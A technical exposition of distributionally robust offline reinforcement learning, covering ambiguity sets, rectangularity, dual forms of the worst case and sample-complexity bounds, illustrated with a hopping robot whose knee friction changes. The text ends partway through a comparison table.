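# Distributionally robust offline reinforcement learning under changed transition dynamics

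## Learning from logs of one environment for use in another

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible over time. The program usually learns by trying an action, observing what follows and adjusting. Such experiments cost money and can do harm when they involve a physical machine or a patient, so offline reinforcement learning works only from a log of what some earlier controller did.

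A policy learned from logs of one environment may have to work in another. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that a real mobile robot can differ from its simulator in sensor noise, action delay, friction and mass, among other settings, and that current control policies can fail dramatically after even mild changes. Distributionally robust offline reinforcement learning tries to guard against this by looking for the policy whose worst performance, over a set of environments similar to the logged one, is as good as possible.

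For example, engineers might record a one-legged robot in a laboratory for some weeks as it tries to hop forward without falling. When the robot then goes outdoors, the cold thickens the lubricant in its knee, and the added friction makes the same motor command bend the knee less than it did in the log.

### The decision problem and the log

The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states and a transition kernel $P$, which gives the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. For the hopper, a state records joint angles, height and speeds, an action is a set of motor torques, and the reward is the distance gained. Friction affects $P$.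 The definitions below assume finitely many states and actions, as if the angles and torques had been rounded to a grid.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It may use the whole history or choose at random; a policy that depends only on the current state is stationary. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. It appears in almost every result on the subject because, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) notes, the complexity of most algorithms grows with it.

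The value function $V(s)$ gives the expected return from state $s$. For the best policy under a known kernel it satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big).$$

The right-hand side can also be used to update any guess for $V$. Each update gives a better guess, and repeated updates converge to the true optimal values. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state then gives an optimal policy, which is stationary and deterministic. Solving a long problem by one-step updates in this way is called dynamic programming.

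In the offline setting, the learner does not know $P$ and has to learn from a dataset of $N$ records $(s,a,r,s')$. The earlier controller determined which state-action pairs occur in the dataset and how often. Every next state $s'$ comes from the nominal kernel $P^o$, which describes the environment where the data were logged, here the laboratory with its particular knee friction.

### The best worst case

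An ordinary offline algorithm estimates the values under $P^o$ and stops there. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from the observation that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, while estimates of those probabilities are often far from accurate. Their remedy, which Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, developed independently, replaces the single kernel by a set $\mathcal P$ of kernels and changes the objective to

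$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy, its value under the worst kernel in $\mathcal P$, as if an adversary chose the kernel after seeing the policy. The set $\mathcal P$ is called the ambiguity set, or the uncertainty set in many papers. Iyengar takes the term "ambiguity" from decision analysis, where "uncertainty" refers to chance with known probabilities and "ambiguity" to chance with unknown ones.

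The usual ambiguity set is a ball around the nominal kernel. For each state-action pair it contains every distribution over next states within distance $\rho$ of the nominal one:

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\{\,p:\ D(p,P^o_{s,a})\le\rho\,\}.$$

The radius $\rho$ sets how much change the policy must withstand. Papers mostly use total variation, KL divergence or chi-square divergence for $D$. Total variation is the easiest to interpret, because a distance of 0.1 means that moving a tenth of the probability from some outcomes to others turns one distribution into the other.

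The one-step update changes accordingly. The robust Bellman operator $\mathcal T$ puts the lowest expected next value in place of the expected next value:

$$(\mathcal T V)(s)=\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big).$$

An example with invented numbers shows how this can change a decision. Suppose the hopper can make a long hop, which lands upright with probability 0.9, or a short one, which always lands upright in the logged data. The immediate rewards are equal. An upright landing is worth 10 after the long hop and 8.9 after the short one, and a fall is worth 0. Under the nominal kernel, the long hop is better, with a value of 9 against 8.9. With a total variation radius of 0.2, the adversary moves 0.2 of probability from landing upright to falling for either hop. The long hop loses more because its upright landing is worth more. Its value drops to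 7 and the short hop's to 7.12, so the robust policy chooses the short hop.

Repeated updates converge to a unique fixed point from any starting guess. To see why, take two guesses $U$ and $V$ that differ by at most $\delta$ in any state. Fix an action and let $p$ be the worst distribution for $V$. Under $p$, the expected value of $U$ is at most $\delta$ higher than that of $V$, and the worst case for $U$ cannot be higher than its expected value under $p$. So the worst case for $U$ exceeds the worst case for $V$ by at most $\delta$. The same holds with $U$ and $V$ exchanged, and taking the best action does not widen the gap. Since the update multiplies these values by $\gamma$, the two guesses differ by at most $\gamma\delta$ after one update. The update is therefore a contraction, and convergence follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem. Iyengar proves the result this way for arbitrary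 sets $\mathcal P_{s,a}$, convex or not.

Finding the extra minimum adds computation at every step. For sets built on KL divergence, Nilim and El Ghaoui's earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), gives an algorithm with the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary recursion. In Iyengar's timings, on random problems with 500 states, 10 actions and chi-square sets, the robust and ordinary versions both needed about 150 rounds, and a robust round took nearly twice as long. The gap was wider at 2,000 states, where the robust version took 650 seconds and the ordinary version took 136.

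Iyengar also compared robust with ordinary policies on random Markov chains, each estimated from one sample path, where the only decision is when to stop. At the 95% confidence level, the robust policies earned about 15% less reward on the estimated chain, but their worst-case reward was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary ones. He suggests that the two kinds of policy differed in only a few critical states. He calls the experiments preliminary, and they concern small problems in which the whole ambiguity set is known.

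### Rectangularity

The contraction proof shows that the robust update has a unique fixed point, but not that this fixed point is the robust value, which is the minimum over kernels of the return over a whole run. For the two to be equal, the ambiguity set needs a particular shape.

The update lets the adversary choose a distribution for each state-action pair separately. If $\mathcal P$ consists of all combinations of these choices, so that $\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a}$, then the adversary's choice at take-off does not restrict its choice at landing. The minimum over the future then splits into a minimum over the next step and, inside it, a minimum over everything after. Dynamic programming needs this split, and the product structure that permits it is called rectangularity. Iyengar claims that the robust Bellman equation characterizes the robust value if and only if some such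 assumption holds, and he faults Nilim and El Ghaoui's original report for stating the recursion without it.

If the true uncertainty set is not a product, the updates still converge, but to the worst case over the smallest product set that contains it. This worst case is a lower bound on the robust value and may be very loose. For example, varying the hopper's joint friction does not produce a product set, because that single number shifts all the transitions together.

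*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review, explains that under (s,a)-rectangularity, the form just described, the adversary in effect reacts after seeing the action, while under s-rectangularity, a milder form, it commits to the transitions out of a state before the action. The milder form still permits dynamic programming, but the best policy may have to randomize among actions. Panaganti and colleagues use (s,a)-rectangularity, under which some stationary, deterministic policy is always optimal.

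Rectangularity also allows the adversary to choose a new distribution each time the robot returns to the same state, whereas a robot outdoors may have the same stiff knee all day. Iyengar shows that, for stationary policies, the robust value is the same whether or not the adversary may switch, because an adversary facing a stationary policy has a best response that is also stationary.

Without rectangularity, dynamic programming can fail, as a small example of Grand-Clément's shows. A single parameter $p$ governs the transitions out of two different states. The most harmful value is $p=1$ for a run that starts in the first state and $p=0$ for a run that starts in the second. If a coin toss decides the starting state, the adversary must choose one value for both, and the policy can exploit this. The best policy for the coin toss is then no longer best for a start in the second state. Dynamic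 programming needs one value for each state that stays valid wherever the run began, and no such set of values exists here.

Memory can also become useful. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, two possible kernels differ in which of two actions leads to the rewarding state. A policy that picks an action at random once, observes the resulting state and then sticks to the right action beats every stationary policy. At $\gamma=0.9$, his formulas give it a worst-case return of about 4.3, compared with 2.4 for the best stationary policy. A hopper that could infer its knee friction from the first few hops would have the same kind of advantage.

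Computation is a more serious obstacle. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, credit Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with proving that, for general ambiguity sets, it is NP-hard to compute the robust value of even one given policy, let alone find the best one. NP-hard means that a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for many problems for which no fast method is known.

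Grand-Clément's notes adapt a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues that shows why the robust value can be hard to compute without rectangularity. The proof uses a network of $n$ points joined by arrows. The points are the states, there is only one action, and only the starting point gives a reward. The adversary chooses the probabilities of moving along the arrows, but the probabilities into each point must add up to one, as must those out of it. This condition links the choices at different states, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. The adversary tries to delay returns to the start, and its best possible result is a return every $n$ steps, which makes the total reward $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. It can achieve this if and only if the network contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Computing the robust value would therefore settle whether such a round trip exists, which is a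 standard NP-hard problem.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that the general case is also hard to approximate. *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) identifies an exception, a family of sets that bound the deviation from the nominal kernel in a norm. But Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the two rectangular forms are the only ones for which dynamic programming works whatever the rewards. Some other sets work when the reward does not depend on the next state, but for each of these there is a rectangular set that gives every policy the same robust value. Rectangular sets are therefore common for computational reasons. Grand-Clément and colleagues also mention that researchers introduced other sets because rectangular ones seemed too conservative.

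### Too few data and changed dynamics

People use ambiguity sets to address two concerns, which the literature does not always distinguish. The log may be too short to estimate the nominal kernel accurately, or the robot may be deployed where the transition kernel is different.

The early papers address the first. Iyengar estimates each transition probability as the fraction of times that taking action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$ in the log. He then draws a KL ball around the estimated distribution, just large enough to contain the true one with a chosen confidence. Its radius is a quantile of a chi-square distribution divided by twice the number of visits to the state-action pair. With ten possible next states and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.085 after 100 visits and 0.00085 after 10,000.

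Suppose the cold shifts a probability of 0.1 from the hopper landing to it falling. The outdoor distribution is then at total variation distance 0.1 from the logged one, so by Pinsker's inequality the KL divergence between them is at least 0.02. If we treat the estimate as exact for simplicity, the radius of Iyengar's ball drops below 0.02 after roughly 425 visits, and from then on the ball excludes the outdoor distribution. With a shorter log, the ball may contain it, but only by luck.

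Wiesemann and colleagues derive a confidence region from the observed history and guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that their policy will do at least as well as its worst case over that region. The method was designed for the process that produced the history, so the guarantee does not extend to a robot whose knee has stiffened since the data were collected.

More data reduce estimation error, but they don't reduce a real change in dynamics. Protecting against that change requires a radius that stays fixed as the log grows. This radius can't be estimated from the log, so someone has to know or guess how far the friction may drift. Panaganti and colleagues treat $\rho$ as a level of robustness chosen beforehand. With a fixed radius, we still need data to estimate the centre of the ball.

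How well they do so depends on which transitions the log contains. If the laboratory controller never let the hopper lean far forward, recording more hops with that controller won't show what happens when it does. Coverage, or concentrability, measures how well the logged state-action pairs include those that the relevant policies would visit. Panaganti and colleagues require broad coverage. For every possible policy, the frequency with which it would visit a pair under the nominal kernel can be at most a fixed multiple of that pair's frequency in the data. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, require coverage only for the best robust policy, but they also have to cover where that policy would go under changed dynamics, since a stiff knee can put the robot in postures that the same policy would never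 have reached in the laboratory.

Where coverage is thin, the common remedy is to subtract a pessimism penalty from the value estimate. The penalty is large for a posture that appears three times in the log and almost zero for one that appears ten thousand times, so the policy learns to keep to what is well represented in the log. Because the penalty accounts for estimation error, it shrinks as data accumulate. The minimum over the ambiguity set remains however much data there is, since it accounts for changed dynamics.

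An algorithm for short logs and changed dynamics needs both a penalty for limited data and a worst case over transition probabilities, and Shi and Chi point out that the penalty from ordinary offline learning can't simply be added on. In the ordinary one-step update, the expected next value is linear in the transition probabilities, so an error in the estimated probabilities carries over in a simple way. The worst case over a ball around those probabilities depends on them nonlinearly and in general has no closed formula. It is also harder to estimate, because every record comes from the nominal kernel while the minimum is over all the kernels in the ball. A dual form makes the estimate possible by rewriting the minimum as an expression in the nominal kernel alone.

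## Computing the worst case from logged transitions

Let $p$ stand for the nominal distribution over next states, $P^o_{s,a}$, and $q$ for the distribution that the adversary chooses from the ball around it. Even if $p$ were known exactly, searching for the worst $q$ directly would involve one unknown for every possible next state. The dual form reduces this to a search over a single number. It involves $p$ only through averages, which an algorithm can estimate from logged next states.

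Suppose one of the hopper's hops can end in three ways. Under the nominal kernel, the robot lands cleanly with probability 0.7, stumbles with probability 0.2 and falls with probability 0.1. These next states have values 10, 6 and 0, so the nominal mean is 8.2.

### Total variation

With a total variation radius of $\rho$, the adversary does the most harm by moving a probability of $\rho$ from the best next states to the worst. With $\rho=0.1$, it turns a tenth of all hops from clean landings into falls. The probabilities become 0.6 for a clean landing, 0.2 for a stumble and 0.2 for a fall, and the mean is 7.2. If $\rho$ exceeds the probability of the best next state, the adversary moves all of that probability and takes the rest from the next best state. At $\rho=0.8$, no clean landings remain, half of the stumbles become falls, and the mean is 0.6.

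The dual form reaches the same numbers without constructing $q$. Pick a number $\eta$ between the lowest value $V_{\min}$ and the highest, cap every next-state value at $\eta$, take the nominal mean of the capped values and subtract $\rho(\eta-V_{\min})$. The largest result over all $\eta$ is the worst case:

$$\min_{q:\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(q,p)\le\rho}\mathbb E_q[V]=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\mathbb E_p[\min(V,\eta)]-\rho\,(\eta-V_{\min})\Big\}.$$

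The right-hand side is a lower bound on $\mathbb E_q[V]$ for every $\eta$ and every $q$ in the ball. Capping $V$ at $\eta$ cannot raise its mean, so $\mathbb E_q[V]\ge\mathbb E_q[\min(V,\eta)]$. The capped values all lie between $V_{\min}$ and $\eta$, so moving a probability of $\rho$ lowers their mean by at most $\rho(\eta-V_{\min})$.

One choice of $\eta$ attains the bound, namely the value of the last state from which the adversary takes probability. Nothing above $\eta$ then remains under the worst $q$, so the cap makes no difference there. Every bit of moved probability has dropped from a capped value of $\eta$ to $V_{\min}$, which costs exactly $\rho(\eta-V_{\min})$. (If $\rho$ is large enough to push everything onto the worst state, $\eta=V_{\min}$ does the job.)

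In the example with $\rho=0.1$, the best cap is $\eta=10$, which leaves all values unchanged and gives $8.2-0.1\times10=7.2$. A cap of 6 gives only $5.4-0.1\times6=4.8$. At $\rho=0.8$, the cap of 6 is better because it gives $5.4-0.8\times6=0.6$, while the cap of 10 gives $8.2-0.8\times10=0.2$.

Panaganti and colleagues write the capped mean equivalently as $\eta-\mathbb E_p[(\eta-V)_+]$, where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The expression in braces is concave in $\eta$, so a simple one-dimensional search finds its maximum.

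When the number of states is small, an algorithm can replace $p$ with observed frequencies. Panaganti and Kalathil (2021) do this in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. They draw the same number of next states for every state-action pair from a simulator, build the ball around the resulting frequencies and repeat the robust update until it converges.

### KL divergence

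The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{s'}q(s')\log\frac{q(s')}{p(s')}$. Its dual form comes from a family of reweighted distributions. For a number $\lambda>0$, let

$$q_\lambda(s')=\frac{p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda},\qquad Z_\lambda=\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big].$$

The exponential factor shrinks the probability of good next states and, after division by $Z_\lambda$, raises that of bad ones. A small $\lambda$ makes the shift strong. Substituting $q_\lambda$ into the definition of KL divergence gives an identity that holds for every $q$:

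$$\mathbb E_q[V]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\lambda\log Z_\lambda+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\lambda).$$

The last term is never negative, and any $q$ in the ball satisfies $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le\rho$. So $\mathbb E_q[V]$ is at least $-\lambda\log Z_\lambda-\lambda\rho$, whatever $\lambda$ we choose. Equality holds when $q=q_\lambda$ and $q_\lambda$ lies exactly at distance $\rho$. This gives

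$$\min_{q:\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\rho}\mathbb E_q[V]=\sup_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

For the hopper with $\lambda=5$, the exponential factors for values 10, 6 and 0 are 0.135, 0.301 and 1. Multiplying them by the nominal probabilities gives 0.095, 0.060 and 0.100, which add up to $Z_5=0.255$. Dividing by this sum gives reweighted probabilities of 0.372 for a clean landing, 0.236 for a stumble and 0.392 for a fall. The reweighted distribution has a mean of 5.13 and a KL divergence of 0.34 from the nominal distribution. The dual gives the same answer for $\rho=0.34$, since $-5\log 0.255=6.83$ and $6.83-5\times0.34=5.13$. Other choices of $\lambda$ give lower dual values at this radius, such as 5.04 at $\lambda=4$ and 5.07 at $\lambda=6$.

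The drop to 5.13 is not directly comparable with the 7.2 from total variation because the two balls differ greatly in size. The size of a ball depends on the divergence as well as the radius. The KL adversary's distribution lies at total variation distance 0.33 from the nominal one, more than three times the earlier radius of 0.1. A KL ball of radius 0.046 would be enough to contain the distribution that gave 7.2.

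As $\rho$ grows, the best $\lambda$ falls towards zero. It reaches zero when $\rho$ is at least $\log(1/\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the nominal probability of the worst next states. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) take this condition from Hu and Hong (2013) in *DR-SAC*, an algorithm for continuous control tasks. The hopper falls with probability 0.1, so $\lambda$ reaches zero at $\rho=\log 10\approx2.3$. At this value of $\rho$ and above, the adversary can make every hop a fall, and the worst case is 0.

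*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the whole robust learning problem becomes what the paper calls a worst-path problem once $\rho$ reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. The adversary can then force any transition that has positive probability in the nominal kernel, so it no longer matters how probable each one was in the log.

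### Chi-square and Wasserstein sets

The chi-square divergence is $\sum_{s'}(q(s')-p(s'))^2/p(s')$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a ball of radius $\rho$ lets the adversary lower the mean by at most $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_p(V)}$. If the shift that achieves this would make some probability negative, the values again need a cap:

$$\min_{q:\,\chi^2(q,p)\le\rho}\mathbb E_q[V]=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\mathbb E_p[V_\eta]-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_p(V_\eta)}\Big\},\qquad V_\eta=\min(V,\eta).$$

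The hopper's next-state values have variance 9.96. With $\rho=0.1$ no cap is necessary, and the worst case is $8.2-\sqrt{0.996}\approx7.20$. This nearly equals the total variation result, but only by coincidence. The worst distribution is different (0.574, 0.244 and 0.182) because the chi-square adversary moves probability from clean landings to stumbles as well as falls.

A Wasserstein ball needs a distance $d$ between states. The cost of changing $p$ into $q$ is the amount of probability moved times how far it travels, and the ball contains every $q$ that costs at most $\rho$. Its dual is

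$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\Big[\min_{x}\big(V(x)+\lambda\,d(s',x)\big)\Big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance moved, and each next state $s'$ moves to the state $x$ with the lowest sum of value and penalty. Suppose a stumble is at distance 1 from both a clean landing and a fall, which are 2 apart. With $\rho=0.1$, the adversary does the most harm per unit of distance by turning stumbles into falls. The worst-case value is 7.6, which the dual attains at $\lambda=6$.

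If every two distinct states were at distance 1, the inner minimum would become $\min(V(s'),V_{\min}+\lambda)$, which is the total variation dual with $\eta=V_{\min}+\lambda$. With a more realistic distance, a slight shift in every next state counts as a small change, which makes the Wasserstein ball attractive for robots. But the algorithm has to search for the worst nearby state for each logged transition, including states that may not be in the log.

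### Next states that the log cannot contain

The balls also differ in which next states they allow. KL and chi-square divergence both divide by $p(s')$, so they are infinite if $q$ gives any weight to a next state with nominal probability zero, and no ball of finite radius includes such a $q$.

Suppose this hop never ended in a fall in the laboratory, and the nominal probabilities were 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The mean is then 9.2. A KL adversary can at most turn every landing into a stumble, so the worst-case mean never drops below 6, however large the radius. If cold weather makes the robot fall, no KL ball around the laboratory kernel contains the cold-weather kernel. If the nominal kernel allows only one outcome for an action, as in a simulator without random noise, the KL ball contains only that outcome and offers no protection.

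A KL ball can include distributions in which rare events are much more common. If the hopper fell once in a thousand hops and otherwise landed cleanly, a ball of radius 0.34 would include distributions in which it falls about 9% of the time. However, about three quarters of logs with 300 such hops would contain no falls, and a ball around the observed frequencies would then exclude falls altogether.

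Total variation has no such restriction. With the same probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 and $\rho=0.1$, the adversary turns a tenth of the hops into falls, and the worst case is 8.2. The dual gives this answer only if $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value over all states, not just over the next states that occur. Using only clean landings and stumbles would give $V_{\min}=6$ and a worst case of 8.8.

According to *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), earlier papers derived the total variation dual from a general theory of divergences that implicitly requires $q$ to be zero wherever $p$ is. Lu and colleagues prove that the formula holds without this requirement. They mix a little of the uniform distribution into $p$ so that every state has positive probability, apply the known result, and let the added part shrink to zero.

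### The fail state

A program that stores values in a table can look up the lowest one. Panaganti and colleagues consider this search infeasible when there are millions of states or when a neural network replaces the table. They instead assume a fail state, which has zero reward and which the system never leaves under any kernel in the ambiguity set. Their example is a robot that has collapsed and can't get up. Since all rewards in their model are at least zero, no state has a lower value than the fail state, so $V_{\min}=0$. The expression to maximize becomes $\mathbb E_p[\min(V,\eta)]-\rho\eta$, which can be estimated from the log.

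The assumption also supplies knowledge that the data may lack. Lu and colleagues describe a learner that can only gather data by acting in the nominal environment. It starts in a good state, and the nominal kernel keeps it there forever. The total variation adversary sends it with probability $\rho$ to a bad state, where one of two actions gives a better chance of getting back. Because the learner never visits the bad state while gathering data, it cannot find out which action is better. Lu and colleagues prove that every learning algorithm suffers a loss that grows in proportion to the number of runs, which they call the curse of support shift. If the adversary instead sends the learner to a fail state, the learner doesn't need data from that state, because no action there is better than any other.

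*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) proves a related result for two-player games. If a fail state has positive probability under the nominal kernel, some worst-case kernel in the total variation set uses only next states that the nominal kernel can produce. The proof takes any worst-case kernel and moves the probability it gives to all other next states to the fail state. This can't raise the expected value or increase the distance from $p$. KL sets don't need a fail state for this result, so *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) makes the fail-state assumption only for total variation.

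The formula requires only $V_{\min}=0$, which can hold without a fail state. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a state with no reward leads to a rewarding state with probability exactly $\rho$. The adversary reduces that probability to zero, so the state's robust value is zero even though escape is possible under the nominal kernel.

Lu and colleagues show that when there is a fail state and $V_{\min}=0$, the worst case over a total variation ball equals $(1-\rho)$ times the worst mean over a smaller set, in which no probability exceeds its nominal value by more than a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$. In the original three-outcome example, the adversary removes the best tenth of the probability. The rest has a mean of 8.0, and $0.9\times8.0=7.2$. The factor of 0.9 applies again at every later step, which in effect lowers the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\rho)$. With $\gamma=0.99$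 and $\rho=0.1$, the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about nine. A robust policy for this ball therefore prepares for a one-in-ten chance at each step that the robot is knocked over for good, whereas a stiff knee would more likely make all the hops slightly worse.

Making the assumption when it is false changes the worst case. Lu and colleagues note that adding a fail state to an ordinary decision problem doesn't change the optimal values, because no transition leads to it. With $\rho>0$, the adversary would shift probability to it. If the worst real state were a stumble worth 6, setting $V_{\min}=0$ would lower the worst case from 8.8 to 8.2 in the example without nominal falls.

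### One next state per record

So far we have estimated the averages under $p$ from many next states for the same state-action pair. Continuous states rarely if ever repeat exactly, so a real robot's log has only one next state for each pair. For the KL dual, this causes what Cui and colleagues, following older work, call the double-sampling problem.

The KL expression is hard to estimate from few samples because it takes the logarithm of an average. If a single next state with value $v$ stands in for the average, the expression becomes $-\lambda\log e^{-v/\lambda}-\lambda\rho=v-\lambda\rho$, and the exponential reweighting disappears. With $\lambda=5$ and $\rho=0.34$, this estimate averages $8.2-1.7=6.5$ over the hopper's three outcomes, while the correct value is 5.13. Using two independent next states per pair would reduce the average to 6.05. Because $-\log$ is convex, small samples make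 the worst case look better than it is on average, which makes the method less cautious than intended.

The problem gets worse if the algorithm also picks $\lambda$ separately for each record. The best choice is then $\lambda=0$, so the estimate is $v$, and its mean is 8.2. This estimate has no robustness, because a KL ball around a single observed outcome contains only that outcome.

For total variation, $p$ appears in the formula only through the mean of $\min(V,\eta)$. With $\eta$ fixed, a single logged next state gives an unbiased estimate of that mean, and errors cancel over many records. $\eta$ must not depend on the particular next state in a record, because each record would then contribute $0.9v$ and the result would be 7.38 instead of 7.2. Panaganti and colleagues therefore use the whole log to learn $\eta$ as a function of state and action.

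Cui and colleagues conclude that for KL sets one can't simply fit the dual to the log in this way, and they train a generative model to supply several next states per pair. Their argument holds for the formula above, but a second search variable gets round it. For any $x>0$, $\log x=\min_t\,(xe^{-t}+t-1)$, so

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]=\max_t\ \lambda\Big(1-t-\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-V/\lambda-t}\big]\Big).$$

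The average is no longer inside a logarithm, so one next state again gives an unbiased estimate for fixed $\lambda$ and $t$. But the algorithm would have to learn $\lambda$ and $t$ as functions of state and action. When $\lambda$ is small, the exponential also makes a few bad outcomes dominate the average, so the estimate may be very noisy even though it is unbiased. The chi-square dual has a similar difficulty, since a variance can't be estimated from one next state.

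### A price instead of a radius

An algorithm can avoid the search over $\lambda$ by fixing it in advance. The adversary may then choose any distribution, but it pays for the distance, and the robust update uses

$$\min_q\big\{\mathbb E_q[V]+\lambda\,D(q,p)\big\}$$

in place of the minimum over a ball. This is divergence regularization. The contraction proof for the robust Bellman operator carries over, because the added cost does not depend on the current guess for $V$.

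For KL divergence, the identity used to derive the dual gives the penalized worst-case value directly as $-\lambda\log\mathbb E_p[e^{-V/\lambda}]$. For the hopper at $\lambda=5$, this is 6.83. The adversary picks the same reweighted distribution as before, which has a mean of 5.13, and the penalty adds 1.70. The double-sampling problem remains because the expectation is still inside a logarithm.

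For total variation, the result is simpler. Moving a unit of probability from a state worth $v$ to the worst state lowers the expected value by $v-V_{\min}$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so the adversary moves all of a state's probability if $v-V_{\min}>\lambda$ and none otherwise. The update becomes the nominal mean of $\min(V,V_{\min}+\lambda)$. With a fail state, $V_{\min}=0$, so an algorithm only has to cap next-state values at $\lambda$ and has no dual variable to learn. At $\lambda=8$, the hopper's clean landings are valued at 8 instead of 10, and the regularized value is 6.8.

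Replacing the radius with a penalty gives up control over how far the kernel may move. A radius limits the change at each state-action pair separately and does not depend on the units of reward. The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is in units of reward, and the adversary changes the kernel more where the values of the possible next states differ more. If we divide the hopper's three values by ten and keep $\lambda=5$, the KL divergence of the chosen distribution drops from 0.34 to 0.002, although the robot's dynamics are the same.

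A policy's regularized value still gives a guarantee for a ball of radius $\rho$. Under any kernel in that ball, the penalty at each future step is at most $\lambda\rho$, so the policy's true return is at least its regularized value minus $\gamma\lambda\rho/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda=8$ and $\rho=0.1$, that deduction is about 79, far more than any value in the example. The fixed radius is therefore better for someone who knows roughly how much the dynamics will drift and wants a useful guarantee for that amount.

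## Proofs for finite state spaces: how much data a robust policy needs

The dual forms turn the worst case into averages that an algorithm can estimate from logged next states. These estimates have errors, and an error in one state's value spreads to every state that leads to it. For problems with finitely many states and actions, several papers prove how many transitions keep the total error small. The sample complexity is the number of transitions that suffices, or that every algorithm needs, to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

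In what follows, $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms. For comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning with a simulator needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions. With 100 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, this comes to 1.6 million. Values can reach 10 in this case, so $\varepsilon=0.5$ allows an error of 5% of the maximum.

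### Full coverage

The first proofs assumed data on every state-action pair. *Finite-sample regret bound for distributionally robust offline tabular reinforcement learning* (Zhou and colleagues, 2021) covers KL sets and logs in which each pair appears with at least some minimum frequency. Panaganti and Kalathil assumed a simulator that generates the same number of next states for each pair. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) also uses simulated data.

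For total variation sets, Panaganti and Kalathil prove that $S^2A/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ transitions are enough, which is $S/(1-\gamma)$ times the ordinary requirement. The extra factor arises because they bound the error for all value functions at once, using a fine grid over the $S$-dimensional space of value functions. They do this because the algorithm computes its values from the same data as its kernel, so the bound has to hold for whichever value function results. They were unsure whether the factor reflected a real difficulty in the problem. Their chi-square bound has the same form, with an additional factor that grows with $\rho$.

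The KL bound is much larger because of the logarithm in the dual form. The average inside the logarithm, $\mathbb E_p[e^{-V/\lambda}]$, can be as small as $e^{-1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))}$, and when it is that small, a slight error in estimating it causes a large error in its logarithm. Panaganti and Kalathil's bound therefore grows exponentially with the effective horizon. Zhou and colleagues' bound does too, although according to Panaganti and Kalathil, Zhou and colleagues did not specify the exponential dependence.

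Yang and colleagues' bound for KL sets depends on $P_{\min}$, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal kernel, instead of an exponential term. They also prove that the estimated optimal robust value is approximately normally distributed in large samples, with an error that halves when the data quadruple. Their bounds are generally larger for s-rectangular sets, where the adversary chooses the transition probabilities before the agent acts.

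Shi and Chi later improved on all three KL results. The comparison of bounds below uses 100 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\rho=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a smallest probability of 0.01, and sets the unspecified constant in the exponent to 1.

| KL sets, full coverage | Sufficient number of transitions | In the example |
|---|---|---|
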